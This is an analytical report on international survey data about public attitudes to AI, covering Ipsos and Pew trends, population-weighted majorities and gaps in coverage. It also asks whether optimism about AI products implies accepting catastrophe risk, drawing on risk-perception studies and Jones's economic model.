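Ipsos publishes a country average each year, but the list of countries changes slightly, so the average can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 80% of people agree with a statement in one country, 60% in a second and 40% in a third. The average is 60%. If a country at 50% replaces the first, the average falls to 50%.

The set of countries surveyed changed after the first wave in 2021. China and Saudi Arabia, which had the highest scores on the benefits item that year, were missing in 2023, but Indonesia and Thailand had joined with scores nearly as high. The effects of these changes on the published average largely cancelled out. It rose by 2 points, from 52% to 54%, compared with a rise of about 3 points among countries in both waves.

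Published figures for the most recent change disagree. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that the average for the benefits item rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and concludes that optimism is rising. But Ipsos (2025) puts the 2025 average at 56%. Stanford HAI had Chinese data that Ipsos did not publish, but even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, adding China to the other 30 countries would have raised the average only to 57%, so the 59% figure may be a mistake. Among the 30 countries that took part in both years, agreement rose by 1.6 points rather than 4.

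### The same 24 countries from 2021 to 2025

The country averages below cover the same 24 countries in each of the Ipsos surveys of 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. India also took part in all four, but it is excluded because Ipsos stopped relying on online interviews alone there after the first wave.

| Average share who agree that AI products and services | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
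| have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 52% | 52% | 53% |
| make them excited | n/a | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| make them nervous | 39% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nervousness rose by 12 points in 18 months, the same increase Ipsos (2023) reported in its own comparison of 24 countries. It rose in all of them, by between 1 point in South Africa and 24 points in Italy. In 2023, 51% or 52% of every age group said they were nervous, so no single generation accounted for the rise.

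While people became more nervous, agreement with the benefits item also rose in 18 of the 24 countries. In Britain, agreement rose by 8 points and nervousness by 15.

A year later, Ipsos (2024) asked whether nervousness had peaked, with people growing more comfortable as they got used to AI, or had only reached a plateau before rising further. The 2025 results look more like a plateau, as nervousness regained the point it had lost and rose by about one more. Ipsos interviewed an average of about 770 people per country, so chance alone can easily move one country's score by 5 points between waves, and the 24-country average by about 1. The small rise in 2025 is probably real, but it is much smaller than the jump before 2023.

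The next table gives the results for some individual countries, including India and Indonesia, which are not in the averages above.

| Country | Benefits, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Nervous, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | n/a | 78% | 80% | 85% | n/a | 48% | 48% | 43% |
| Mexico | 65% | 73% | 70% | 70% | 38% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| Malaysia | 65% | 69% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
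| India | 71% | 65% | 62% | 67% | 53% | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| South Korea | 62% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| Brazil | 57% | 64% | 56% | 58% | 35% | 51% | 47% | 46% |
| Italy | 50% | 55% | 53% | 53% | 26% | 50% | 43% | 44% |
| Germany | 37% | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% | 46% | 44% | 46% |
| Japan | 42% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% |
| Britain | 38% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
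| United States | 35% | 37% | 39% | 42% | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| France | 31% | 37% | 41% | 41% | 32% | 52% | 49% | 50% |

Although the average has been flat since 2023, nervousness kept rising in Mexico, Japan, Colombia (from 45% to 56%) and Hungary (from 46% to 55%). It fell in Italy, Brazil, South Korea and South Africa. These changes follow no obvious regional pattern.

Stanford HAI points out that nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country. The rise is too large to be chance, but half of it reversed a 7-point drop the year before, so the net increase since 2023 was 7 points. Indians' belief in AI's benefits also rose between 2024 and 2025, by 5 points.

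### Whether sceptical countries are catching up

The table groups countries by their 2021 answers and follows the same groups through each wave to show whether the divide between them is closing. The optimistic group consists of the nine countries, out of 24, that scored 57% or more on the benefits item in 2021: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, South Korea and Türkiye. The sceptical group consists of the nine that scored 40% or less: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States. The table omits the six countries in between (Argentina, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Poland and Spain). The gap is the optimistic group's average minus the sceptical group's, calculated before rounding.

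| Item and group | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, optimistic countries | 63% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Benefits, sceptical countries | 36% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| **Gap in benefits** | **27** | **25** | **23** | **22** |
| Excited, optimistic countries | n/a | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Excited, sceptical countries | n/a | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| **Gap in excitement** | n/a | **29** | **26** | **27** |
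| Nervous, optimistic countries | 40% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Nervous, sceptical countries | 43% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| **Gap in nervousness** | **−3** | **−7** | **−7** | **−5** |

On the benefits item, the gap between optimistic and sceptical countries narrowed by 5 points in a little over three years. The sceptical countries' average rose by nearly 8 points, while the optimistic countries' average rose by 2. All nine sceptical countries rose, Germany the most. Excluding the United States, the only developer country among the 18, barely changes these results. In 2025, there was still no majority in any of the nine that saw more benefits than drawbacks. At this pace, the gap would take another 14 years to close.

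Some of the narrowing could be a statistical artefact. When countries are grouped by a single survey, the sceptical group will include some whose samples happened to be unusually sceptical that year, and their scores will tend to rise in the next survey even if opinion hasn't changed. If the groups are based on the 2025 results instead, the nine most optimistic countries are the same, and the only change at the bottom is that Germany has overtaken Hungary and Japan. The gap then narrows by about 4 points rather than 5, so this effect explains little of the narrowing.

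Sampling error can matter a great deal for single countries. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* concluded that Western countries were slowly warming to AI and singled out the Netherlands, where agreement with the benefits item had risen the most, from 33% to 43%. Agreement there fell to 36% in 2024 and returned to 43% in 2025. Dutch opinion may not have swung this much, since two of the four samples may have been slightly off.

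"Warming" is also a doubtful description of the change in the sceptical countries, which are no more excited about AI than they were in 2023. The gap in excitement shrank only because the optimistic countries became less excited, with Mexico and Brazil each falling by 9 points. The two groups were almost equally nervous before ChatGPT, but since then the sceptical countries have been 5 to 7 points more nervous. Germans and Australians were more likely in 2025 than in 2021 to think AI useful, and also more likely to be uneasy about it.

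The trend also depends on which optimistic countries are compared. Five of the nine are in Latin America, and their average on the benefits item was 64% in both 2021 and 2025, so the sceptical countries narrowed the gap with them as their own average rose. In Southeast Asia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand joined the survey only in 2023. Together with Malaysia they averaged 71% that year and about 76% two years later. This was a faster rise than in the sceptical countries, and the gap between the two groups widened from 31 to 33 points. Southeast Asia, the most enthusiastic region, is therefore moving further from the West, at least among the connected and mostly urban people whom Ipsos reaches there.

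The developer countries did not converge either. Stanford HAI reports that between the first wave and 2025, agreement rose by 9 points in China and 7 points in the United States, where it had started at less than half China's level.

These gains can disappear. Britain fell to 38% on the benefits item in 2026, the same level as in late 2021.

### Pew's American series

Ipsos added several statements to its questionnaire between the first two waves, including ones about excitement and data protection. People can answer a question differently when the questions around it change, so the additions could have raised reported nervousness in every country at once. A series from another pollster is therefore a useful comparison.

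Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021, in surveys of a randomly recruited panel. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the figures.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
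| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Both surveys show American opinion shifting at about the same time. Concern barely moved between 2021 and 2022, rose by 14 points by 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Ipsos found that American nervousness rose by 11 points between its first two waves and changed by only 1 point over the following two years. Because the two surveys used different questions and different kinds of sample, the jump is unlikely to be a product of the Ipsos questionnaire or panels. The evidence is weaker for other countries, which have no comparable yearly series to check the Ipsos results against.

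The new concern came mostly from people who had been ambivalent. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Americans who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited by 5. By 2026, half as many were mainly excited as in 2021.

This looks less favorable to AI than the Ipsos results for the same country, where belief in benefits rose from 35% to 42% and excitement rose from 36% in 2023 to 38% in 2025. Both can be true, since someone who has begun to find AI useful may also have become more worried about it.

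The latest apparent rise in concern, from 50% to 52%, could be chance, because the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center notes that most of the increase among Americans aged 30 and over came in the first two years of the series, whereas concern among adults under 30 is still rising. This continued rise hardly affects the overall figure because adults under 30 are a small part of the population.

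### Possible causes

ChatGPT's release between the 2021 and 2023 Ipsos surveys is the obvious explanation for the rise in nervousness. The World Risk Poll found almost no change in worldwide expectations of AI between 2019 and 2021, so worry does not seem to have been growing for years beforehand.

Two other results from the 2023 Ipsos survey fit this explanation. The share of people who expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years had risen by 7 points since 2021, while the share who thought it had already done so had risen by only 1 point. So people became nervous when AI began to seem important, mostly before they noticed much effect on their own lives.

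But other events in those 18 months could also have changed opinion. Ipsos conducted its 2023 interviews between 26 May and 9 June, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Italy, where nervousness rose the most, had blocked ChatGPT for most of April over data protection. The ban may not explain the rise, since France had no such ban and nervousness there still rose by 20 points. Two surveys a year and a half apart can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of news about it. They also can't show what people were nervous about, since the survey question mentions only products and services.

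Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who used an AI tool every week nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 18% to 34%. But over roughly the same period, none of the three Ipsos averages for the 24 countries moved by more than about 2 points. Using a chatbot may do little to change what people think of AI, or it may have reassured some people and alarmed others in similar numbers, which an average would not show.

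Fear for one's own job doesn't explain much of the recent movement either, because it has hardly changed. On average, 36% of workers told Ipsos in both 2023 and 2024 that they expected AI to replace their current job, and 37% did in 2025, although the lists of countries differed slightly. This question may miss a growing fear for other people's jobs, or for the jobs today's students hope to get. Fear about those future jobs could be one reason young Americans are becoming more concerned, but Pew's series doesn't measure the reasons for their concern.

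Pew's June 2026 survey shows no new jump in American concern, but it predates September, when, according to Axios, the risk of extinction became a subject of wide public debate. In 2023, opinion shifted by more than 10 points between one survey and the next, and a shift of that size since September would not yet appear in Pew's series.

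## What a population-weighted count shows

The yearly Ipsos averages can't show what most people think, because they give Singapore the same weight as India, which has about 250 times as many people. Counting countries has the same problem. Chalfant reports mostly positive feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, but that count doesn't reflect how many people live in the other three.

The formula for a population-weighted share is

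*P* = Σ(*nᵢpᵢ*) / Σ*nᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the population of country *i*, *pᵢ* is the share of its respondents who hold a given view, and Σ is the sum over all surveyed countries.

### Ipsos and Pew weighted by population

The table below applies the formula to the 2025 Ipsos item on benefits. The population figures are UN projections for 2026, taken from the country list on Worldometer, a statistics website.

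| Country | Population (millions) | See more benefits than drawbacks | Implied number (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 67% | 989 |
| United States | 349 | 42% | 147 |
| Indonesia | 288 | 85% | 245 |
| 27 other countries | 1,440 | 57% | 814 |
| All 30 countries | 3,554 | 62% | 2,195 |

The weighted share is 62%, compared with the country average of 56% that Ipsos published. The calculation uses separate scores for 13 countries, which have 84% of the surveyed population, and regional or group averages for the other 17. This approximation should affect the total by less than a percentage point.

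Neither Ipsos nor Pew published Chinese results for 2025, so excluding the developer countries only means excluding the United States. Agreement in China was about 87% in 2025, judging by the 78% that Ipsos recorded in 2021 and the nine-point rise that Stanford HAI reports. Including China would raise the weighted share from 62% to 69%, a big difference for a claim about the whole world.

The next table repeats the calculation for the nervousness item and for Pew's 2025 results (Poushter et al.). The first row gives means for Ipsos and medians for Pew, and its nervousness figure covers only 24 of the 30 countries.

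| | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Mainly excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counted equally | 56% | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Weighted by population | 62% | 57% | 29% | 15% |
| Without the United States | 64% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| Without the United States and India | 61% | 48% | 34% | 15% |

Indians make up about 45% of the people in the surveyed non-developer countries, so an error of 10 points in the Indian result would move the total by 4 or 5 points. But the favourable majority on the benefits item doesn't depend on India, because people in the other countries are nearly as favourable. India's score would have to fall from 67% to below 37% for the majority to disappear. Indonesia affects the result more relative to its population, and excluding Indonesia, India and the United States lowers the favourable share to 57%.

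The nervous majority disappears without India, and it is also very recent. With India's 2024 score, from before nervousness there rose 14 points, the nervous share across non-developer countries would be 49%.

Weighting Pew's survey results by population lowers the measured level of concern about AI, entirely because of India, where few people were mainly concerned but many gave no answer. After weighting, Indians account for three quarters of the missing answers in the non-developer countries. Excitement hardly changes under any of these calculations.

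### The countries that are missing

A survey that leaves out some countries can still set limits on the share of the relevant population that holds a view. Suppose the survey covers a share *c* of that population, and a share *p* of the people it covers hold the view. The true share then lies between *cp*, if nobody in the missing countries holds the view, and *cp* + (1 − *c*), if everybody there does. If the survey covers 55% of the population and 60% of those covered are favourable, the true share could be anything from 33% to 78%.

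INED's *All countries*, a set of UN figures compiled by the French demographic institute, puts the world population at 8.30 billion in 2026, or 6.54 billion without the United States and China. The non-developer countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey account for 49% of that 6.54 billion, and those in Pew's survey account for 50%.

Both surveys therefore miss about half of the people the critics' claim is about. The largest countries missing from both are Pakistan (259 million people), Bangladesh (178 million), Russia (143 million), Ethiopia (139 million), Egypt (120 million), the Philippines (118 million) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (116 million). Ipsos also omits Nigeria (242 million), which Pew covers.

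Africa is the biggest gap in the Ipsos survey. South Africa is the only African country in it, and the rest of the continent has about 46% of the people living in non-developer countries that Ipsos didn't survey. Other surveys conflict on what those people think. Nigeria was the most favourable country in the Melbourne study and in the June poll reported by GZERO Media, but in the 2021 World Risk Poll, no more than 30% of people in any African region expected AI to mostly help. The evidence from Asia is also mixed. The Vietnamese were among the most favourable in the June poll, while Filipinos were the most concerned in the International Social Survey Programme's survey.

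Pew's newest survey fills part of the gap. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, between February and June 2026. If Pew kept all the countries from 2025, at least 58% of people in non-developer countries live in a country the survey covers.

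Early results suggest that the new countries won't produce a majority for either side. APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey, lists five countries where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, only 10% were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so at least 80% must have felt both equally or given no answer.

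### Children, people offline and missing answers

The calculations so far weight countries by their whole populations, although pollsters interview only adults or, in some surveys, older teenagers as well. The age tables in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* imply that about 2.4 billion people, or 29% of the world, are under 18. That share varies widely between countries. Nigeria has twice as many people as Japan but only slightly more adults, because about half of Nigerians are children.

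Weighting countries by adult population instead of total population makes little difference. The share of people in Pew's non-developer countries who were mainly concerned rises by less than half a percentage point. Coverage rises by two or three points because many of the missing countries have young populations.

"Most people" is more sensibly read as "most adults", since hardly anyone who talks about majority opinion means to include children in the total. Children would matter more if the phrase were taken literally. Adults make up roughly 4.5 billion of the 6.5 billion people in non-developer countries, so if children counted in the total but not as holding an opinion, more than 70% of adults would have to share a view before most people did.

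People without internet access are a bigger problem for the Ipsos result. If the survey represents only internet users in India, Indonesia and South Africa, and internet use in those countries is 55%, 70% and 75% respectively, its coverage of people in non-developer countries falls from 49% to about 37%. Treating the Indian sample as representing only internet users is probably roughly right, because even the people Ipsos interviews face to face there are unusually urban, educated or affluent.

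The majority within the surveyed countries could still be favourable after this correction. If offline people in those three countries are 16 points less favourable than people online, as in the World Risk Poll, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks falls from 64% to about 60%.

"Don't know" answers can change the result in either direction. Pew's published percentages include people who gave no answer, which makes it harder for any view to reach a majority. Excluding them from the non-developer total raises the share who feel equally concerned and excited from 42% to 49%, and the share mainly concerned from 27% to 32%.

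Awareness is also much lower when countries are weighted by population. In the median country in Pew's survey, 86% of people had heard at least a little about AI. The population-weighted share is 64%, or 61% without the United States. In the surveyed non-developer countries, about 83% of adults who had heard of AI would have to view it favourably for most adults there to hold a favourable view based on some knowledge of it.

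The high Ipsos scores for India and Indonesia are hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that, in the same year, only 46% of Indians and 54% of Indonesians had heard even a little about AI. If the Ipsos percentages hold among people who had heard of AI, and nobody else has a view, the favourable share of all adults would be 31% in India and 46% in Indonesia. Changing only those two countries lowers the population-weighted favourable share across the surveyed non-developer countries from 64% to 44%.

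That may be too strict, since people can enjoy a translation app without knowing it uses AI. But it means the favourable majority depends partly on counting people who had no opinion before an interviewer asked, or on assuming they think like their better-connected neighbours.

### Which majority claims survive

The next table tests six claims about people in non-developer countries. It takes the survey answers at face value, without correcting for habits such as agreeing with any statement. The limits assume nothing about the missing countries, and people who gave no answer do not count as holding the view. The last column shows what share of people in the missing countries would have to hold the view for a majority overall to hold it.

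| View | Share in surveyed countries | Limits for all non-developer countries | Needed in missing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | 64% | 31–82% | 37% |
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos) | 56% | 27–78% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 27% | 14–63% | 73% |
| More excited than concerned (Pew) | 16% | 8–58% | 85% |
| More concerned, or equally both (Pew) | 69% | 34–84% | 31% |
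| More excited, or equally both (Pew) | 57% | 29–79% | 43% |

All six ranges include 50%, so arithmetic alone doesn't settle any of the claims. Some can still be judged under the mild assumption that the missing countries are no more extreme than the surveyed ones.

On that assumption, most people in non-developer countries are not mainly concerned about AI. If every missing country were as concerned as Italy, where half of people were mainly concerned, the overall share would be 39%. It would reach 46% if everyone who gave Pew no answer were also mainly concerned. It is even less likely that a majority are mainly excited, because that share would be 22% if every missing country were as excited as Israel.

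The favourable majority in the Ipsos survey is plausible but far from secure. If the missing countries were all as sceptical as France, where 41% agreed, the total would be about 52%. After the correction for people offline, however, a majority would require 40% of people in the missing countries to agree, so the French level would only just be enough. The result could depend on Africa. If 30% of Africans outside South Africa agreed, roughly the highest regional share who expected AI to mostly help in the 2021 World Risk Poll, a majority would require 42% agreement in the other missing countries, about the level in the United States, even without the offline correction. That is quite possible, but Ipsos did not survey these people, so a favourable majority of everyone in non-developer countries remains a guess. The case for a majority among all adults is weaker still, because so many had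 never heard of AI.

The claim that most people are nervous about AI has less support, because it already depends on one year's result from India. For it to hold, at least 44% of people in the missing countries would need to be nervous, and the shares in Japan, Indonesia and South Korea are all lower than that.

If 64% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and 56% are nervous about it, then between 20% and 56% hold both views. The totals don't show whether most people do.

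Critics and supporters of the AI industry could also each cite a majority from Pew's results. Critics could point out that 69% of people in the surveyed non-developer countries are at least as concerned as they are excited, and supporters that 57% are at least as excited as they are concerned. Both would probably remain majorities if the missing countries were added. They overlap because both include the 42% of people who chose "equally". Some of those people may feel neither emotion, so neither figure is good evidence of a settled attitude.

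The World Risk Poll depends much less on guesses about missing countries, and it found no majority for either side. In 2021, its worldwide results, weighted by population, were 39% for "mostly help" and 28% for "mostly harm". Much of that 11-point lead came from China, where 56% expected AI to mostly help. Without China and the United States, about 35% expected AI to mostly help and 32% expected it to mostly harm, assuming that Chinese people were as likely to expect harm as East Asians in general. The remaining third chose neither. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed, but no later survey of general attitudes has covered enough of the world to show a majority in either direction.

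## Whether expecting benefits means accepting catastrophe risk

Even if most people outside the United States and China do think that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, as the Ipsos survey suggests, the AI industry's critics could still be right that the same people would reject the risk of catastrophe. That depends on how well people's answers about benefits predict whether they would accept a risk that the interviewer never mentioned.

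### The case for the inference

"Drawbacks" in the benefits item can include any harm, however grave, and someone who thought AI would probably kill her children would be unlikely to agree that it had more benefits. If respondents weigh everything they know about AI, those who agree have already counted the worst outcomes and still judge the benefits to be greater. They can do this without knowing how probable those outcomes are, just as drivers accept a chance of death every day though few could say how large it is.

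Many of the countries with the most favourable answers in online surveys are places where extra money would do people a lot of good. The World Risk Poll's results on genetically modified food suggest that need makes people more tolerant of some risky technologies. If AI brings rapid growth, a family in Jakarta with no savings may have better reason to gamble on it than a comfortable family in Utrecht.

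If a person has weighed everything and still favours AI, she must think the chance of catastrophe is below her break-even risk, the highest chance at which she would still accept AI. But if she thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, her answer shows only that she would accept that chance, and she might refuse one in a hundred. Ipsos doesn't ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, so a country where hardly anyone had thought about extinction could score very high on the benefits item, whatever risk its people would accept.

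### What the benefits item leaves out

Even that limited conclusion assumes that people had advanced AI in mind. The Ipsos statement is about "products and services using AI", which most respondents presumably took to mean things they had used or seen advertised. They could think these do more good than harm and still not accept the risks of advanced AI.

Enthusiasm for existing AI products is also largely enthusiasm for benefits that people could keep without accepting the risk of catastrophe. If companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, a shopkeeper who likes her translation app could still use it. She should therefore weigh the risk against only the extra benefits that more powerful systems would bring.

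The word "more" can also lead people to count benefits and drawbacks instead of weighing them. Someone who thinks of five conveniences and one possible disaster could truthfully agree that there are more benefits.

Expecting more drawbacks than benefits from AI also doesn't show that someone would reject a risk of catastrophe. A French respondent who expects more drawbacks may be thinking of the chatbot that replaced his bank's telephone line, and he might accept a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for a cure for dementia. Critics who dismiss Indonesian optimism about AI products as irrelevant to extinction can't consistently cite French pessimism about the same products as evidence that the French would reject the risk.

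### How liking a technology lowers its perceived risk

Inferring that people accept catastrophe risk because they expect benefits also assumes that they judge benefits and dangers separately before comparing them. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) gives reason to doubt this. It found that people tend to judge risky activities as low in benefit and beneficial ones as low in risk, and that this pattern is linked to their overall opinion of the activity.

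People who see a technology as useful tend to see it as safe, which is odd because risk and benefit probably rise together in reality. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but governments tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. They propose that people use an "affect heuristic", a mental short cut in which they judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. For example, someone who likes mobile phones will call them both useful and safe.

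Finucane and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had to give each rating within roughly five seconds, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 in this group and −0.12 among the students with no time limit.

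In the second, 213 students in Oregon read short texts that covered either the risks or the benefits of a technology. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating for nuclear power from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text did not cover benefits. But when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted in only 45% of cases and moved the opposite way in 23%.

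Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about large benefits lowered perceived risk by about 0.6 points out of ten, and reading about large risks lowered perceived benefits by about 1 point. Reading that benefits were small did not make a technology seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings are the cause. People may instead reason, for example, that a technology with such benefits would not be in wide use if it were dangerous.

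Under either explanation, optimism about AI is weaker evidence that people accept its risks. An Indonesian who hears mostly about what AI can do for her may conclude that it is also fairly safe. Her favourable answer then reflects how little danger she sees, so we can't tell from it how she would answer if told the chance of catastrophe was 5%. But a shift of 0.6 points is modest and unlikely to reassure anyone who already expects a disaster.

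### How people weigh the risks and benefits of AI

Studies of AI suggest that people consider risks but usually give them less weight than benefits. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 Germans each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, from creating jobs to perceiving humans as a threat. The average risk and benefit ratings together explained 96% of the variation in how positively people viewed the statements, with standardized weights of 0.71 for benefits and −0.50 for risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) likewise reports that benefits mattered more than risks to both experts and the public, and that risks mattered less to experts.

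The German study found no significant relation between how likely people thought a development was and how positively they viewed it. This is reasonable, because someone can think a cure for cancer would be good without expecting one. But it means we can't infer what probability of harm people would accept from how positively they rate a development, or from their answers to the benefits item.

People who are more optimistic about AI may still care just as much about its dangers. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues' *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared 60 people in China with 52 in Germany. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but they gave risks (−0.46) and benefits (0.48) about equal weight. The Germans gave benefits (0.72) about twice the weight of risks (−0.34). These were small convenience samples, so the result may not hold for either country. If it does, coming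 to see AI as dangerous could quickly make people in China less optimistic.

Some people see both large benefits and large risks, which the affect heuristic does not predict. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites growing evidence that this combination is common. Latin Americans in the Melbourne study also scored high on both. The inference from expecting benefits to accepting risks is stronger for these people, since a failure to notice risks can't explain their favourable answers. But the risks they have in mind are typically privacy violations, biased algorithms or lost jobs, and accepting those is very different from accepting a chance of extinction.

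Mentioning extinction would probably also change how people weigh the benefits. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants received either a positive or a negative account of robots working alongside people in factories. After the positive account, perceived risks and benefits affected their overall judgement independently. After the negative one, perceived benefits improved that judgement less when the risks seemed high. A question about everyone dying is far more negative than an account of factory robots, so people's answers to the mild Ipsos wording may not predict well how they would answer a question about extinction.

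### How much risk growth could justify

Economists instead work out what risk a person ought to accept, given how much she values money and life. In Charles Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. That value falls slowly with logarithmic utility, but with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 it falls so fast that even unlimited wealth can't raise well-being above a certain level.

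Jones considers an AI that brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Under logarithmic utility, society should run it for 40 years, until people are too rich for further growth to justify the risk. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction would be about one in three. In the case where the value of extra consumption declines faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start under either assumption.

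So two people who expect the same benefits from AI and agree about the danger would give the same answer to the benefits item, even though one could rationally accept eight times as much total risk as the other.

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's later work, Chevalier (2025) suggests extending Jones's approach to separate national governments, each acting for its own citizens. The analysis would then not have to assume that every country shares equally in the growth.

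### A worked example with rich and poor people

A simplified version of the model, with a single decision, shows how much a person's own share of the growth matters. Suppose a person has consumption *c*, which gives her utility *u*(*c*), and that death has a utility of zero. If advanced AI goes well, it permanently multiplies her consumption by *g*, so that *g* = 2 is a doubling. If it goes badly, which has probability *p*, she dies. The gamble is worthwhile as long as

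(1 − *p*) × *u*(*gc*) ≥ *u*(*c*)

and her break-even risk is therefore

*p*\* = 1 − *u*(*c*) / *u*(*gc*)

The table uses two utility functions, *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c* and *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the American average of about $40,000 a year. As consumption rises, the value of extra consumption falls faster under the first function than under the second. Both fit Jones's estimate that a year of life at the American average is worth six years' consumption. The people in the table and their gains are invented.

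| Yearly consumption | Gain if AI goes well | Break-even risk, 7 − 1/*c* | Break-even risk, 6 + ln *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (*c* = 1) | Doubles | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| $40,000 (*c* = 1) | Rises by 2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| $10,000 (*c* = 0.25) | Doubles | 40% | 13.1% |
| $10,000 (*c* = 0.25) | Rises by 2% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Under the first function, doubling the American's consumption raises her utility only from 6 to 6.5, because she is close to the ceiling of 7. Doubling the poorer person's consumption raises her utility from 3 to 5, which is worth a much larger risk. Under the second function, doubling consumption adds 0.69 to each person's utility, and the poorer person accepts slightly more risk only because she has less utility to lose.

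Poverty therefore raises the acceptable risk in both cases, but only if the poorer person receives the gains. If the American's consumption doubles and the poorer person's rises by 2%, the poorer person should accept a third as much risk as the American under the first function and about 1/24 as much under the second. To accept the same risk as the American, she would need a gain of about 7% ($670 a year) under the first function and about 70% ($7,000 a year) under the second.

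She may also be unsure whether she will gain anything. If a good AI outcome gives her only a one in ten chance of doubling her consumption, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, her break-even risk falls from 40% to 6.3% under the first function and from 13.1% to 1.5% under the second. Two thirds of the poorest Brazilians in Edelman's poll expected real advantages for people like themselves, and a person who believes that should accept more risk than a similar person who doesn't. Expected benefits are evidence about one quantity in the formula, but the utility function and the perceived danger remain unknown.

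The 40% figure is somewhat doubtful because the first function gives life zero value at an income of about $5,700 a year. Under that function, someone living on $6,000 a year would accept a 91% chance of death in return for doubling their income.

The figures for Americans are also uncertain. Economists usually estimate the value of life from small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and people may consider a 10% chance of death more than a thousand times worse than a 0.01% chance. Even the usual estimates imply considerable caution. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) points out that valuing a life at $10 million implies a willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person.

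### Longer lives, children and future generations

The worked example leaves out health, which may be the best reason to accept a high risk. Suppose AI adds 10% to a person's remaining life and nothing to her income. Her lifetime utility rises by 10%, so her break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%. This result is the same for rich and poor and under both utility functions. For the average American, extending forty remaining years to forty-four would therefore justify more risk than doubling income does under the first function.

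In his fuller model, Jones calculates the highest one-off chance of extinction that society should accept. He compares an AI that only makes people richer with one that also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk-aversion parameter | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
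| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

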